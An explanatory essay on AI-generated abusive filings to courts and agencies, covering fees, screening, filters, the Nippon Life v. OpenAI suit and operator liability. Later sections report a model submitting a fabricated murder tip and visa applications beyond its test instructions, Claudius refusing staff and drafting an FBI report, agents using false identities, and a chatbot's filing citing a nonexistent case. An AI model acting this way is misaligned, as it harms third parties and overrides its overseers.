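The check stops almost two honest complaints for every abusive one in the first case, and 72 abusive complaints for every honest one in the second. The phone code could therefore be a reasonable precaution or a serious obstacle, and the CFPB introduced it without publishing a reliable estimate that would show which.

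Some groups would fail these checks more often than others. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, said in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that a limit on complaints per phone number would hurt poor households where several adults share a phone. Limits on complaints from one internet address, which the industry has also requested, would affect people who use computers in libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. In the same article, Joann Needleman, a lawyer who leads a financial services practice, supported the February changes because duplicate complaints were burying the real ones. Both may be right, since a flood of copied complaints or a badly designed filter can keep an honest complaint from being answered.

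Identity checks can be especially hard for someone escaping an abusive partner. The partner may control the phone account and see the verification code, or the person may be using a substitute address that doesn't match other records. People without a passport or driver's license can't pass a document check. An institution that keeps copies of documents has to protect them, because a thief could use them to impersonate their owners elsewhere.

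The CFPB has also accepted complaints by phone and mail, which helps people who can't use the online system. But people who file by mail can still fail an identity check. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, found her former husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and once through the CFPB. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request had come from her. The next month, she sued all three bureaus.

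## Fees, screening and limits that apply to every filing

Fees, early screening and page limits apply to the filing itself, so they can still work when an institution doesn't know who sent it. A $405 filing fee, for example, is the same whether the filer is a real person, an impostor or software. But honest filers have to meet these requirements too. When the United States made prisoners pay to sue and Britain charged workers to bring employment claims, the number of claims fell steeply, with no sign that the remaining ones were stronger.

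### What a fee adds to the cost of filing

The US federal courts charge $405 to open a civil case, about double the median state fee, according to Shah and Levy. Someone who filed 1,000 federal suits would owe $405,000, whatever names were on them. Payment also leaves a trail through a bank or card company, although the trail may lead first to someone whose card was stolen. An AI agent can pay only if someone has given it access to money.

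In the deterrence model, the fee raises c. In the hypothetical court that could impose 100 fines a year, cheap drafting had lowered the number of abusive filings at which fines stopped deterring to about 316. A $405 fee would cut the net gain from each filing from $950 to $545, so the fines would deter until there were about 550 abusive filings.

A fee does much less to deter a single suit. A harasser may think it worth paying $405 to make someone spend $5,000 on a motion to dismiss. Federal district courts also charge by the case, so a litigant who files ten motions pays nothing extra. New York's main trial court charges $45 per motion, so the same ten would cost $450. Fees are also a poor fit for police reports and complaints to regulators, because they would discourage people from reporting crimes and dangers.

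### People who can't pay, and people who did

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1915, people who declare under penalty of perjury that they can't afford the fee may file without prepaying it. Someone using an invented identity can make this declaration just as easily, and prosecutors can't charge an invented person with perjury.

However, roughly three-quarters of the recent growth came from people without fee waivers, who would normally have had to pay. *The New Pro Se* reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, while the share with waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. That works out to about 550 more cases a quarter with waivers and about 1,720 more without.

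The most likely reason is that the fee was never their main obstacle. Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which US lawyers charged an average of $292 an hour and common disputes cost between $2,754 and $6,370. A chatbot can remove much of that expense for someone who can afford the $405 fee but not several thousand dollars for a lawyer. A higher fee might deter some of these people, but it would do so regardless of whether their claims were good.

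### When prisoners had to pay

Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in 1996, after a sharp rise in lawsuits by prisoners. It combined several defenses:

- Poor prisoners still owe the filing fee, but pay it in installments from their prison accounts.
- A prisoner who has had three cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient must pay the full fee in advance, unless he is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Lawyers call this the three-strikes rule.
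- Judges must screen prisoners' suits against government bodies and officials at an early stage.
- Prisoners must use the prison's own complaint procedure before they sue over prison conditions.

The installments are small but can last for years. After a first payment based on the prisoner's recent balance or deposits, the prison sends the court 20% of each month's income whenever the account holds more than $10. A prisoner with an income of $20 a month would pay $4 a month and need more than seven years to pay off the $350 of the fee that a waiver doesn't cancel.

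The law professor Margo Schlanger measured the Act's effects in *Inmate Litigation* (2003). Prisoners' federal civil rights cases fell from about 39,000 in 1995 to about 22,000 in 2001, a drop of 43%, while the number of people behind bars rose by 23%. Schlanger found no increase in the share of cases that prisoners won or settled, although that share should have risen if the Act had mainly removed weak cases. She concluded that the Act had made even strong constitutional claims harder to bring and to win.

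Because all the rules took effect together, the drop doesn't show how much the fee contributed. The rules are also easier to enforce against prisoners than against other filers. The prison knows who prisoners are and where they are, and it controls their money, so a three-strikes rule works on them in a way it couldn't on an operator who changes names.

### When workers had to pay

Britain's experiment is easier to interpret because the main change was a fee. From July 2013, a worker in England, Wales or Scotland had to pay £390 to take a simple employment claim, such as one for unpaid wages, through a hearing. Unfair dismissal and discrimination claims cost £1,200. The government wanted users to help pay for the tribunals, and it hoped to discourage weak claims and encourage settlement.

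The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court struck them down in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). By then, the number of claims had fallen by 66% to 70%. The judges noted that since the fees began, a consistently lower share of claims had succeeded and a consistently higher share had failed, so the fees didn't seem to have screened out weak claims.

Fees might deter people with good claims. A worker owed £500 in wages would have to risk a £390 fee to recover the money, and she would get the fee back only if she won and her employer paid. Government research had found that about a third of workers who won received nothing. Even if she could afford the fee, she might sensibly decide not to claim.

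The Court held that the government could charge fees, but not fees that effectively prevented people from enforcing rights Parliament had given them. A fee was unaffordable if people on low or middle incomes had to give up ordinary living expenses to pay it. A fee could also block access by making small claims pointless. The judges found that tribunals also benefit people who don't use them, since employers obey the law partly because they know workers can enforce it. They also found the higher fee for discrimination claims indirectly discriminatory, because women brought a larger share of those claims.

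Neither experiment measured harassment. Fees may have stopped some malicious claims among the thousands that disappeared, but someone determined to hurt a former employer might be more willing to pay £1,200 than a cleaner owed a week's wages.

### Screening before the defendant answers

A judge can protect the target more directly by reading the complaint before the target has to respond. Under § 1915(e)(2), a federal judge must dismiss a fee-waived case if the judge finds that it is frivolous or malicious, that it fails to state a valid legal claim, that it seeks money from someone who is legally immune, or that the plaintiff lied about being poor. The judge can apply this rule without knowing who really wrote the complaint, and many courts apply it before the complaint reaches the defendant, who may then never need a lawyer.

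In principle, anyone whose fee is waived faces early screening instead. The Supreme Court explained in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989) that people who don't pay have less financial reason to hold back a frivolous suit. But a harasser who pays the $405 fee avoids this mandatory screening, as do most of the additional plaintiffs since 2022. Some appeals courts let judges dismiss frivolous cases on their own initiative even when the fee was paid, as the Second Circuit did in *Fitzgerald v. First East Seventh Street Tenants* (2000), but § 1915 doesn't require judges to look for such paid cases.

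Courts might have enough judges at present to extend the check to every self-represented plaintiff. There were 39,167 such cases in fiscal 2025. At half an hour each, they would take about 19,600 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly ten judges. The system has more than 600 district judgeships. Ten times as many filings would take about 100 judges.

Early screening also catches only complaints that are bad on their face. At this stage judges generally assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so a well-drafted lie can pass. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009) require those facts to make the claim plausible. Arbel compares this requirement to "proof of work," the method some cryptocurrencies use to keep out fraud by making participants solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. People usually have some idea how strong their case is, so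 someone who spends days drafting a detailed complaint probably believes in it. A chatbot can produce the same detail in minutes for someone who doesn't. It may also invent facts that make a discrimination claim sound more plausible, and a careless plaintiff may leave them in.

*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, published in Law & Inequality by a writer who worked at a Minneapolis defense firm, describes filings that "looked increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound." Their professional appearance seems to have misled few judges so far. Cases with complaints flagged as AI-written end before the defendant answers more often than other cases. This holds even among dismissed cases, where *The New Pro Se* reports rates of 60.9% for flagged complaints and 53.9% for the rest. But a judge may now have to read the whole complaint to find a defect that used to be obvious from the first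 page.

### Forms, page limits and earlier steps

Standard forms make complaints faster to read by putting the same information in the same place. A form with a question about when the events happened, for example, would expose the missed deadlines that New Jersey's chief federal judge sees in sophisticated AI-written complaints. The federal courts already publish complaint forms for many of the case types that have grown fastest. Shah and Levy found that standard forms existed for 63% of cases in the categories where self-representation was already common, and for none in the other categories.

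Plaintiffs can usually ignore the forms and write their own complaints. *The New Pro Se* flagged a net 4.3% of form complaints for AI-style writing, compared with 13.9% of the others. The difference may only mean that the template's wording hides text written by a chatbot. Forms also make it easier for abusive filers to produce complete complaints, but they save judges time on those complaints too.

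Page and word limits test effort less well than they used to. Arbel argues that they are not "AI-proof," because writing concisely takes a person time, while a chatbot can shorten a document instantly. But they still cap how much the court and the opponent must read in each filing. A 15-page limit would reduce 20 motions of 50 pages each from 1,000 pages to 300. The litigant could then file more motions, so the court would also have to limit their number.

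Another approach is to require people to try to resolve the problem elsewhere first, as the CFPB now does with credit report disputes. US workers generally have to take a discrimination claim to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, before they can sue under the main employment discrimination law. Arbel counts 474,220 discrimination charges filed with the agency between 2009 and mid-2017, and 17,270 employment discrimination lawsuits, or about 3.6% as many. The rule didn't necessarily stop the rest, since some workers settled and others had weak claims. Arbel expects such requirements to filter out fewer people as AI helps them find the right agency and complete its forms. This step can still resolve some disputes before they reach a court, but it also gives a harasser one more institution to use against the target.

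### Judging the request instead of the requester

Under section 14 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body can refuse a vexatious request for information. The law applies this label to the request rather than the person, so someone who has sent a vexatious request can still send a proper one the next day. In *Dransfield* (2012), a tribunal told public bodies to consider the burden of the request, its motive, its value or serious purpose, and any harassment or distress to staff. They can also consider past dealings with the requester.

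Central government departments can also refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of staff time. The limit for most other public bodies is 18 hours. Both can combine similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from people who appear to be acting together or as part of a campaign. If 500 such requests each needed two hours of work, a department could count them as 1,000 hours and refuse them all.

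This rule is one of the few designed for a single campaign that files under many names. The department needs some evidence that the requests are connected, but it doesn't have to find the organizer. A valid request must also include the requester's real name. Staff still have to read the requests and send refusals, and anyone who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator.

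A court would find it harder to copy this rule because wrongly refusing a lawsuit may end someone's only chance of compensation, which is a greater harm than a department causes by wrongly withholding information.

### The arithmetic of an automated filter

Software could screen far more filings than judges can read. A hypothetical filter stops 90% of abusive filings and wrongly stops 5% of genuine ones. The table shows what happens to 8,000 genuine filings as the number of abusive ones rises.

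| | With 2,000 abusive filings | With 80,000 abusive filings |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine filings that pass | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Abusive filings that pass | 200 | 8,000 |
| Abusive share of those that pass | 2.6% | 51% |
| Genuine filings wrongly stopped | 400 | 400 |
| All filings stopped | 2,200 | 72,400 |

The filter is just as accurate in the second case, but more than half of what reaches the judges is now abusive. It still helps, because the judges read 15,600 filings instead of 88,000. But to keep the number of abusive filings that pass at 200, it would have to stop 99.75% of them, and a stricter filter would normally stop more genuine filings too.

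The people the filter wrongly stops also become harder to find. Suppose a clerk spends five minutes checking each rejected filing. Finding the 400 genuine ones would take about 183 hours in the first case and more than 6,000 in the second. The court could instead check only the rejections that are challenged, but an honest person who gave up would lose the claim, and software could challenge every rejection.

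A filter's accuracy can also fall as filers adapt to it. A filter trained on old complaints to treat bad grammar as a sign of a weak case would miss weak cases written with a chatbot, even when the filer wasn't trying to evade it. A filter that looks for AI-written text would flag the many honest people who use chatbots. Arbel adds that detectors make mistakes and at best catch the least sophisticated users. A filter that blocked near-identical filings would have stopped the genuine immigration suits in Vermont.

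Charging for each attempt can make it more expensive to keep revising an abusive filing until it passes screening. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the filer will need ten attempts on average. That may take a few minutes of computer time when filing is free, but it would cost $4,050 at $405 an attempt. An honest person whose filing was wrongly stopped would also have to pay again, unless the court refunded the fee.

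### What courts run now

Courts already use AI to sort cases, process documents, answer questions from the public and help draft rulings. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped write her country's rules on judicial AI. Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and its judges each close more than 2,000 a year on average.

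Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system called VICTOR in 2019 to help decide which appeals raise issues broad enough for the court to hear. VICTOR looks for 28 established themes and can return an "inconclusive" result, and a civil servant makes the final decision. Another high court uses a system called Athos to group appeals that raise the same legal question, so one ruling can settle them all. Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with helping to reduce caseloads, and report that more than 350,000 cases had ended in lower courts by mid-2021. It is unclear from that count how many would have ended there anyway.

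Grouping similar lawsuits could be useful against a hidden operator. If 1,000 lawsuits made the same hopeless argument under different names, a court could decide the argument once, even before it knew that one person was responsible for them all. Grouping would help less if each suit made different false allegations about a different target.

Brazilian courts have also built systems that write text for judges, such as ASSIS, which drafts rulings for Rio de Janeiro's state court from the case file and earlier decisions. Brazil's Resolution 615, issued in 2025, requires human review before AI-generated text goes into a decision. It also prohibits systems that rank people in ways that affect their access to legal rights. The resolution might therefore prohibit a system that scores filers by how vexatious they seem but allow one that groups filings by legal issue.

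The court clerk in Palm Beach County, Florida, uses software that reads new documents and enters their details in the case record. It reportedly made processing four times faster and saves about $2.5 million a year. The software reduces clerks' work, but it also gets abusive filings to the judge and the opponent sooner.

The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on a tool that checks whether default judgments are legally justified. Early results suggest that it can find errors in up to 10% of cases, compared with about 1% for human reviewers. If courts reliably refused default judgments on defective claims, nuisance suits would be less risky to ignore and less profitable to file. The check works the same way whether the plaintiff is a person, a shell company or an invented name.

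### Arbel's case for AI in the courts

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that courts will have to use AI themselves to avoid shrinking people's rights. He compares legal rules to thermostats. When too many cases arrive, judges and legislators raise fees, demand more detailed complaints or make claims harder to prove until the number falls.

Arbel's examples include the prison litigation law and a 2013 Supreme Court decision, *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, which made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had retaliated against them for complaining about discrimination. The Court reasoned in part that an easier test could encourage frivolous claims. Arbel also cites Bert Huang's finding that a rise in administrative cases led appeals courts to examine other civil appeals less closely. An honest plaintiff could therefore lose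 because of a surge in other people's cases.

He expects AI to force more of these adjustments because it weakens the filters that depend on the effort of filing. If chatbots help everyone write a plausible complaint, judges may demand still more detail, and people who can finally sue may get less from the law.

Arbel considers other responses inadequate. Banning AI would hurt people who can't afford lawyers. Spending more money would help, but he thinks the volume of litigation could plausibly double. Even moving the entire $2.7 billion US civil legal aid budget to the federal courts would increase their funding by only about 30%.

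He would instead give judges AI tools that summarize documents and answer questions about them, such as whether a plaintiff has mentioned the legal deadline for suing. He suggests that judges treat the software like a diligent assistant of average ability and check its work whenever a fact matters. He regards robot judges as a distraction. Shah and Levy go further and suggest that an overloaded system might need a new lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI.

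Some of the objections concern fairness. Aziz Huq has written about a right to a human decision, and experiments have found that people perceive human judges as fairer than AI judges. Richard Re worries that judges will reason less carefully if software drafts their opinions, because writing an opinion is part of deciding the case. Arbel accepts much of this criticism where software drafts the ruling, but not where it only helps a judge find a passage in a long document.

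The boundary is harder to keep when judges are short of time. Ferrari and colleagues note that two US federal judges issued factually inaccurate orders drafted with generative AI, which led the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to call for firmer rules in October 2025. That month, New York's courts adopted a policy forbidding judges to use AI for decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves. A judge who dismisses a complaint after reading only an AI summary of it may formally comply, even though the software selected which facts the judge saw.

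Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that faster tools may not reduce the burden. Lawsuits are contests, so when both sides can produce more, each may have to do so just to keep up. They say computers should have made it cheaper to exchange evidence, but lawyers used the growing mass of digital documents to raise their opponents' costs, though they acknowledge that the data on this are limited. They expect judges flooded with filings to take longer or delegate more to assistants, which would delay decisions or make them worse. Even if AI doubled the number of motions courts could handle, litigants could file enough additional motions to use up that capacity.

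Arbel's proposal would also do little for the target of an abusive lawsuit if judges used the tools only after she had responded. By then she might have spent $5,000 on a motion to dismiss, which she wouldn't get back even if a summary saved the judge two hours. To spare her that expense, the court would have to use the time it saved to read complaints before defendants had to respond, including complaints from plaintiffs who had paid the fee.

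## Who answers when an AI system files

Fees and filters reduce abusive filings, but they don't compensate the people who have to answer the rest. If the filer has no money or can't be found, the target may look for someone else to hold responsible. That could be the provider, the company that supplies the AI model, or the operator, the person or business that sets an AI agent running. The best-known attempt to make a provider pay involves a woman who used ChatGPT and whose identity is known.

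### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy until the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all claims over the policy. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, which normally means the plaintiff can't bring it again.

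Nippon Life's complaint against OpenAI (2026) gives the following account, which no court has yet tested. In January 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She then fired her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case.

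The motion was weak but not absurd. Federal courts can reopen a final judgment for reasons such as fraud or new evidence, and a person has one year to ask on those grounds. Dela Torre filed two days before the deadline. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, finding that she had merely had second thoughts about settling.

By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. She filed close to 90 documents across the two cases after the first motion. One was a subpoena demanding Nippon's surveillance records within five days, in a case that had been closed for a year. Another asked the court to make Nippon's lawyer prove that he had been hurt in an accident. One filing cited a case that does not exist. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per document.

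Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, and made three claims:

- Interference with a contract: OpenAI knew about the settlement and deliberately induced Dela Torre to break it.
- Abuse of process: Dela Torre used court procedures to take revenge on Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
- Unlicensed practice of law: OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted legal papers through ChatGPT without a license.

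It seeks $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and court orders barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre more legal help.

### A tool, a lawyer or a product

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports its main arguments. OpenAI said ChatGPT can't practice law because it is a research aid and "not a person." It also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

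OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require, because it only predicts a suitable sequence of words. Kalish (2026) thinks, in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, that OpenAI can't describe ChatGPT this way and also promote it as a help to people without lawyers. But the two positions are compatible, because software can be helpful without understanding its subject, as tax software is when it prepares a correct return.

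Nippon's better reply is that it sued OpenAI, and a company can know and intend things. Nippon argues that OpenAI showed its intent in the way it trained ChatGPT, and learned of Dela Torre's chats by monitoring them. This would greatly expand the meaning of knowledge, because if telling ChatGPT about a settlement counts as telling OpenAI, then OpenAI legally knows everything its users have ever typed into ChatGPT.

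Nippon has also cited legal scholars who found that AI agents show behavior the law associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting without human correction. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon has separately noted that OpenAI called the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 "hyperfocused" on their goal. That comparison is weak because those agents pursued a goal by themselves, while ChatGPT drafted what a user asked for.

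The licensing claim could fail for a different reason, which is the statute Nippon chose. Illinois lets people represent themselves, but it doesn't let an unlicensed friend do the legal work for them. Nippon relied on the state's Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and applies to any unlicensed "person." Kalish points out that Nippon didn't use a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. A judge could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a chatbot's help amounts to practicing law. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026.

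The lawyer Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that Nippon should have treated ChatGPT as a defective product. A court would then ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a reasonable alternative design, without having to decide whether software can practice law or intend anything. Kahana suggests a system that refuses to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, warns users what it doesn't know about their court, and passes an outside review before release.

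In lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November 2026, it was still asking the court to dismiss amended versions of those suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Under *Moorman v. National Tank* (1982), Illinois law also generally bars people from recovering purely financial losses through a product-liability or negligence claim. Like most targets of abusive lawsuits, Nippon has mainly lost money on legal bills.

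### Whether the provider should pay

Providers such as OpenAI are attractive defendants because they are easy to identify and able to pay, both of which the deterrence model requires. Dela Torre has repeatedly told the court that she is poor, so Nippon would be unlikely to recover $300,000 from her. A provider can also change how its chatbot behaves for every user at once, whereas a fine against one litigant affects few others.

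The main argument against provider liability is that it would take legal help away from people who can't get it elsewhere. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a chatbot for help with a lawsuit go on to file an abusive one that costs the target $50,000. If the provider had to pay, its expected liability would be $500 per person helped, more than most people pay for a chatbot in a year. The provider would owe nothing for refusing to help someone with a good case, so it would probably refuse everyone. Nan Zhong, whose discrimination case no lawyer would take, would have had nobody to draft his complaint.

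A chatbot also receives only one side's account of a dispute. Dela Torre claimed that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. If that had been true, she might have needed help challenging the settlement.

Kahana's proposed refusals would still let AI systems give general information about the law, but people without lawyers often need to know how the law applies to them, such as whether their own deadline has passed. Kahana admits some irony in an insurer suing over what he calls the only legal resource the woman in the case could reach. She did have a lawyer, though, and his advice turned out to be right.

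Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, quotes the Georgetown law professor Jonah Perlin, who thinks AI on balance gives people access to courts that they would otherwise lack. Perlin compares chatbots to books of standard legal forms, except that a chatbot's output can look convincing even when it is wrong. Nobody holds the publisher of a form book responsible for a reader's frivolous lawsuit, but a chatbot, unlike a form book, can tell a user that her lawyer is manipulating her.

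One of Nippon's requests, an order barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with this dispute, suggests a compromise. The order would work like a vexatious-litigant order aimed at her drafting tool, without affecting other users. A legislature could make a provider liable only if it kept helping someone after a court had found that person's filings abusive and notified the provider. Dela Torre could still switch to another chatbot, but each provider would have a clear duty that it could manage.

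*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a narrower proposal, a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill could help a user misled by a chatbot, but it would do little for anyone that user then sued.

### Reports that no person decided to make

On July 18, 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The model submitted the tip through a public website, claiming to have seen someone matching the suspect's description near the scene.

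Anthropic was testing how well an AI model could use websites, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*. It told the model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On one page, the model filled in a police tip form, left the optional name and contact boxes blank, and submitted it.

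The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks later, and told the police in early October. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of its kind. In the same month, the US State Department said that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that the department processed none of them.

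The tip is therefore an example of a filing by an autonomous agent, and it shows how easily such cases escape notice. In August 2026, Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence of AI systems using government websites by themselves, but the tip had been in a police spam folder for weeks by then.

Earlier examples came from controlled tests. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model called Claudius run a vending machine business in its offices. After ten days without a sale, Claudius closed the business, noticed that a $2 fee was still being charged, and wrote an email to the FBI's cybercrime division to report a financial crime. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* explains that the email never went out because staff checked all outgoing messages. Other models tried to contact the police in tests that year, and O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* reported no known case outside research.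 In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described AI agents using false identities.

There is still no verified case of an AI system starting a lawsuit on its own. The closest example came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted attention in early 2026. People could bet on when an agent would first sue a human, and something resembling a lawsuit soon appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) argued for skepticism because agents have no legal personhood and people had set up many of them to do things that others would share online.

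### What the law needs from a person

The Philadelphia tip would have been a crime if a person had made it up. Pennsylvania punishes anyone who gives the police information about an offense "when he knows he has no information" about it. But the model isn't a person, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip until September. Other defenses have similar gaps.

| What the rule requires | Where it applies | What is missing when an agent acts alone |
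|---|---|---|
| A signature by a lawyer or party | Rule 11 sanctions | A person who signed or read the paper |
| An ulterior purpose | Abuse of process | A person who wanted to misuse the courts |
| Knowledge that a statement is false | False police reports, § 512(f) claims over takedown notices | A person who knew about the statement |
| Money or property | Fines and costs awards | Anything that the software owns |

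To prove abuse of process in Illinois, Nippon must show both an ulterior motive and an improper act, so its complaint describes Dela Torre's anger at length. If she had instead told an agent to "sort out my insurance" and never looked at what it filed, Nippon would have had the same bills but could not have cited her anger as evidence of motive.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors will have trouble proving a guilty state of mind when an AI agent commits the offense, and suggests that they may turn to civil laws instead. This difficulty doesn't protect a hidden operator who sets up agents to send false reports, because he knows the reports are false.

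### Making the operator responsible

Agency law makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court could likewise treat an agent's lawsuit as its user's and order the user to pay costs. But this would attribute only the agent's actions to the user, not knowledge that the user lacked.

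Negligence law avoids that problem because liability depends on whether the operator took reasonable care. In the Philadelphia case, a court could ask whether a careful company would have let a model invent tasks on live websites without blocking it from submitting forms. Now that the incident is public, the next operator will find it harder to argue that a similar one was unforeseeable. The target would still have to prove a loss that the law compensates, and in many American states legal bills alone don't qualify.

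Strict liability would make operators pay for the harm their agents cause even if they had been careful. This would give them a reason to run fewer risky agents, and targets wouldn't have to investigate how someone else's software worked. But existing strict liability rules rarely cover this kind of harm. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. A person who had to hire a lawyer to answer an agent's lawsuit couldn't recover the fee under them.

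All three approaches require an operator that a court can identify and reach. Fortune (2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.6 million registered agents, but that researchers who inspected its database found only about 17,000 human owners. One of the researchers said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If agents like these filed complaints, an agency could mistake one person's filings for those of many people. Moltbook's database could at least connect accounts to owners, but most agencies would have no such record.

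Agents that people run themselves are harder to trace. According to the ADM+S Centre, a single developer released OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can install on their own computer, as a weekend project in November 2025. If someone runs such an agent with a downloaded model, no provider has an account for them or a record of what the agent did. A target could try to sue the software's developers, but they may have little money and no control over how strangers use it. Making them liable might mostly discourage people from sharing useful software.

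If the operator lives abroad, the target may know who is responsible and still collect nothing. Google's lawsuit against two men in Vietnam over false copyright notices ended with an injunction but no money.

### Whether an AI system can be deterred

On one view, penalties can influence an AI system only through the people who build or run it. Software has no savings to lose and can't go to jail, and a judge's warning to one copy of a model doesn't reach the others. A penalty that leads the developer to retrain or restrict the model can affect every copy. Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the murder tip even though no court had ordered it to, but it also faced criticism from the police and questions from the federal government.

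Others argue that developers should make AI systems follow the law directly, an approach the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call "law-following AI." A system trained this way would refuse to submit a false police report because the report was illegal, whether or not anyone was likely to catch it. The approach would therefore work even when p and q in the deterrence model were close to zero. It would also protect against some users who wanted to misuse the system, but not against those who downloaded a model and retrained it to stop refusing.

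A law professor argues in PhillyVoice that the model behind the Philadelphia tip treated a short list of prohibited actions as complete. A human worker would have known without being told that making up evidence about a murder was wrong. The professor also blames training that rewards a model for completing its task, which can teach it to work around obstacles when it should stop and ask.

Training a model to respect the law could also produce more reports. Claudius treated a $2 fee as a crime, and when staff told it to carry on as usual, it refused, insisting that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. The O'Reilly article predicts that once legislators know AI systems can inform the police, some will want them to. If millions of systems reported everything they found suspicious, the police would have to sort through many honest mistakes. Developers would therefore have to train models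 to follow the law without making them eager to enforce it.

### Identifiers, logs, limits and bonds

An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests that shows where they come from. In a basic version already in use, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests so that a website can confirm they came from OpenAI. This identifies the provider, but an agency would still have to ask the provider which user was responsible. A website also can't assume that a request without an identifier came from a person, because an operator can use an agent that doesn't have one. Humans can instead use personhood credentials to prove they are there.

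Provider logs are the most useful of these tools so far. Anthropic's test records showed where the murder tip had come from, which the police would have struggled to discover from an anonymous form. But no one at Anthropic noticed for more than ten weeks. Kahana wants providers to keep an auditable record of any answer that touches on a legal question.

Logs can also expose honest litigants. On February 10, 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could see documents a criminal defendant had made with Claude. The same day, a judge in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT materials were protected, because she was in effect acting as her own lawyer. Until higher courts settle the question, a litigant who asks a chatbot about the weak points in her case can't be sure the other side won't read the conversation.

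Providers could also limit how many legal documents each account can produce. This might slow down someone who writes hundreds of complaints a day, but it wouldn't have stopped Dela Torre, who averaged about six filings a month between January 2025 and Nippon's lawsuit. A limit below that would interfere with ordinary cases. Providers also usually can't see which drafts a user files.

Software has no assets of its own, but compulsory bonds or insurance would provide money to compensate the targets of abusive filings. Before running an agent that could submit legal filings, an operator would have to deposit money or buy a policy, which a court could use to pay the target. Drivers and some licensed trades have long faced similar requirements, but for AI agents they remain proposals. A $5,000 bond for each agent would tie up $5 million for someone running 1,000 agents, but it would also tie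 up $5,000 for a tenant who wanted one agent to help with a complaint about her landlord.

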